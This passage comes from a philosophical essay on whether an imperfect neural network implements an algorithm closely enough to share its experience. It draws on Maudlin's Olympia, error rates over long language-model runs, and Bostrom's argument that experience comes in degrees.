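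where the bracket is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. If we compare a network with its algorithm and let w_i be the probability that a tester picks input i, this distance is just the failure rate. A score of 99.9% is a distance of 0.001. For interchange interventions, each i is a swap instead of a single input, but the formula is the same. When researchers choose a test distribution, they are therefore also choosing a metric, a rule for measuring distance.

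On tapes 0 to 7, the Olympia with metal in every copy of Klara gives the right answer only on tape 3, unlike the intact Olympia.

| Weight on tape 3 | Total weight on the other seven tapes | Distance between the two machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The machines are the same in every row. In the second row, a machine that can add 1 only to 3 is as close to the intact Olympia as the 99.9% network is to its algorithm. Asiaee's digit networks showed the same effect in practice when the tester swapped units more often.

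The standards differ in how they calculate the distance. Someone who thinks only actual activity matters gives the actual run a weight of 1, and would also have to compare what happens inside the machines, because this distance measures only responses. Someone who uses an operating range spreads the weight over normal inputs. The every-input standard uses the worst case instead of an average, so the distance is 1 if the systems differ on even one input.

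The weights must therefore come from a view about how unrealised possibilities contribute to experience. Campero and colleagues mention that Fekete and Edelman demand an account of how experience could depend on potential activity. A good account might also supply the weights by explaining which possibilities contribute and how much.

Nobody knows L either. To estimate it, researchers would have to change a system's causal structure by a known amount and measure how much its experience changed. People's reports could help when the change affects what their neurons do. But if the change affects only idle parts, the reports stay the same whether or not the experience does. With the weights in the table's second row, L has to be at least 1,000 if hanging the metal ends the toothache, but it could be much smaller if hanging the metal makes no difference. Observing Olympia wouldn't tell us whether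 the toothache ends.

Kanai and Ma add that if tiny physical differences can cause large differences in experience, the distance metric has to take those physical differences into account. That is reasonable, but then we can always answer a counterexample to the assumption by changing the metric. For example, we could give the metal more weight until the two Olympias were far apart. The theorem applies only after someone has found the right metric, and it can't help find it.

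The assumption also requires a very large L if experience has a sharp cutoff. Suppose a machine table has a million rows of equal weight, and a machine has a toothache with 40 faulty rows but not with 41. One more faulty row changes the distance by a millionth and the experience by 1, so L must be at least a million. The theorem then gives no useful guarantee for a network at distance 0.001 from its algorithm. It is informative about imperfect systems only if experience changes fairly gradually as faults accumulate.

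### A failure in a run of 1,000 steps

A network can score well on single interventions and still be likely to depart from its algorithm during a long run. A language model runs the whole network once for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 steps. Suppose the network follows its algorithm with a probability of 99.9% at each step, and that errors are independent. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To have a 99% chance of a run without failures, the network would need to follow the algorithm about 99.999% of the time at each step. By the statistical rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent tests with no failures.

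Errors in a real network may not be independent. If one conversation in 1,000 is in Turkish, and the network fails at every step of those conversations and nowhere else, it is still right at 99.9% of steps. But all its failures fall in 0.1% of conversations, and a Turkish conversation of 1,000 steps contains 1,000 of them. The 99.9% figure doesn't distinguish this network from one that occasionally fails in any language.

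Suppose a network makes its only error at step 400 of a 1,000-step run. Under the every-input standard, the error doesn't affect whether the network was running the program during the other 999 steps. Because it could fail, it wasn't running the program at any step, and this would still be true if it had completed all 1,000 steps by luck. The same reasoning applies to Olympia's rusting chains, even though none of them ever snaps.

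If we look only at the actual run, the first 399 steps are unaffected. The steps after 400 depend on the error. Suppose Klara is adding 1 to 3 and drains the units trough correctly, but leaves the twos trough full by mistake while staying in the carry state. At the fours trough, Klara reads 0, writes 1 and halts. That is the right transition for a machine in the carry state, but the troughs now hold 6. A later step can therefore follow the program on a tape that a correct run from 3 would never have produced.

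Maudlin's sufficiency condition doesn't settle whether such a run produces the experience, because an error changes the sequence of states, and the new sequence might also be sufficient. A functionalist could apply the condition to shorter stretches of the run. If a moment of toothache took 100 steps, the run would contain ten such moments, each with about a 90% chance of being free of errors. An error might then disrupt only the moment in which it occurred, provided the network got back to the right states.

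The network can meet the operating-range standard even though it went wrong, while the Olympia with rusted chains fails it without having gone wrong. A functionalist could defend this seemingly unfair result by saying that an occasional slip leaves most of the network's organisation in place, while weak chains remove nearly everything that distinguished Olympia from the armature. Someone who thinks a toothache depends on what actually happens would reverse the two judgments, or at least worry more about the slip.

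### Experience in degrees

Perhaps a system can have more or less of an experience, so nobody has to find a point at which the experience disappears. Bostrom argues for this in *Quantity of experience* (2006) by considering computers built from unreliable parts. He assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, and looks at runs in which every part happens to give the right output.

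In the simplest case, each part of a computer has a reliable core that a chance device can disable, but no device does so on this run. Bostrom uses Klein's dispositional theory to conclude that the computer has run the program, since the right dispositions were present and active. In another case, some cores are disabled, but the random outputs from those parts happen to be correct. On Klein's theory, this computer has only mimicked the program.

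An interchange test that compares outputs can't distinguish a step that worked properly from one that malfunctioned but happened to give the right output. Suppose a malfunctioning step produces a 0 or a 1 at random. Half of these outputs will be correct, so if 0.1% of steps give the wrong output, about 0.2% have malfunctioned. The chance that 1,000 steps all worked properly is then about 13.5%, while the chance that they all gave the right output is about 37%.

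In Bostrom's most interesting case, the gates themselves are unreliable, so there is no separate core to disable. An AND gate, for example, has a 99% chance of giving the right output. We can imagine a series of computers that all go through the same correct run, starting with one that runs the program on perfectly reliable gates and ending with one that doesn't run the program at all, because its gates ignore their inputs. Bostrom finds it implausible that an infinitesimal loss of reliability could remove the whole experience at some point in between. The experience also couldn't disappear one piece at a time, because all the gates in a given computer are equally unreliable.

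Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly while its quality stays the same. A computer might have 0.85 of a toothache, which would feel no milder than a whole one. He explains that there is less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has a toothache than when two people have identical ones. He also considers saying that it is indeterminate whether the computer runs the program, but thinks fractional quantities could make that answer more precise.

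The argument is also a problem for someone who thinks that only actual activity counts, but that this activity must involve real causation. A perfectly reliable gate gives the right output because of its inputs, while a purely random gate gives it only by chance. If a gate is right 99% of the time and gives the right output this time, it isn't obvious whether the inputs caused that output, or whether causation can be a matter of degree.

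Bostrom's gates are all active, so his argument doesn't show that idle parts matter. But a functionalist who already thinks they do can apply it to the rusting chains. As a chain rusts, the probability that it would snap if pulled could rise gradually from 0 to 1. The toothache could then diminish gradually too, instead of stopping suddenly as in Maudlin's example. It would still be strange for a slack chain to affect a toothache at all.

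An essay on the website Reducing Suffering also allows degrees. It suggests weighing different interpretations of what a system computes by their simplicity, reliability, counterfactual robustness and other criteria. On this view, consciousness is something we attribute to physical systems, so we can choose the weights partly by intuition. A functionalist who thinks there is a fact about whether Sam is in pain can't choose the weights this way.

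Bostrom doesn't give a formula for the quantity of experience, and many formulas would meet the requirement that it change smoothly with reliability. Suppose each step in a 1,000-step run is 99.9% reliable and every step happens to go right. If the quantity of experience is the average of the reliabilities, the network has 0.999 of a toothache. If it is their product, the network has about 0.37. Both quantities equal 1 for a perfect machine and fall smoothly as the parts become less reliable.
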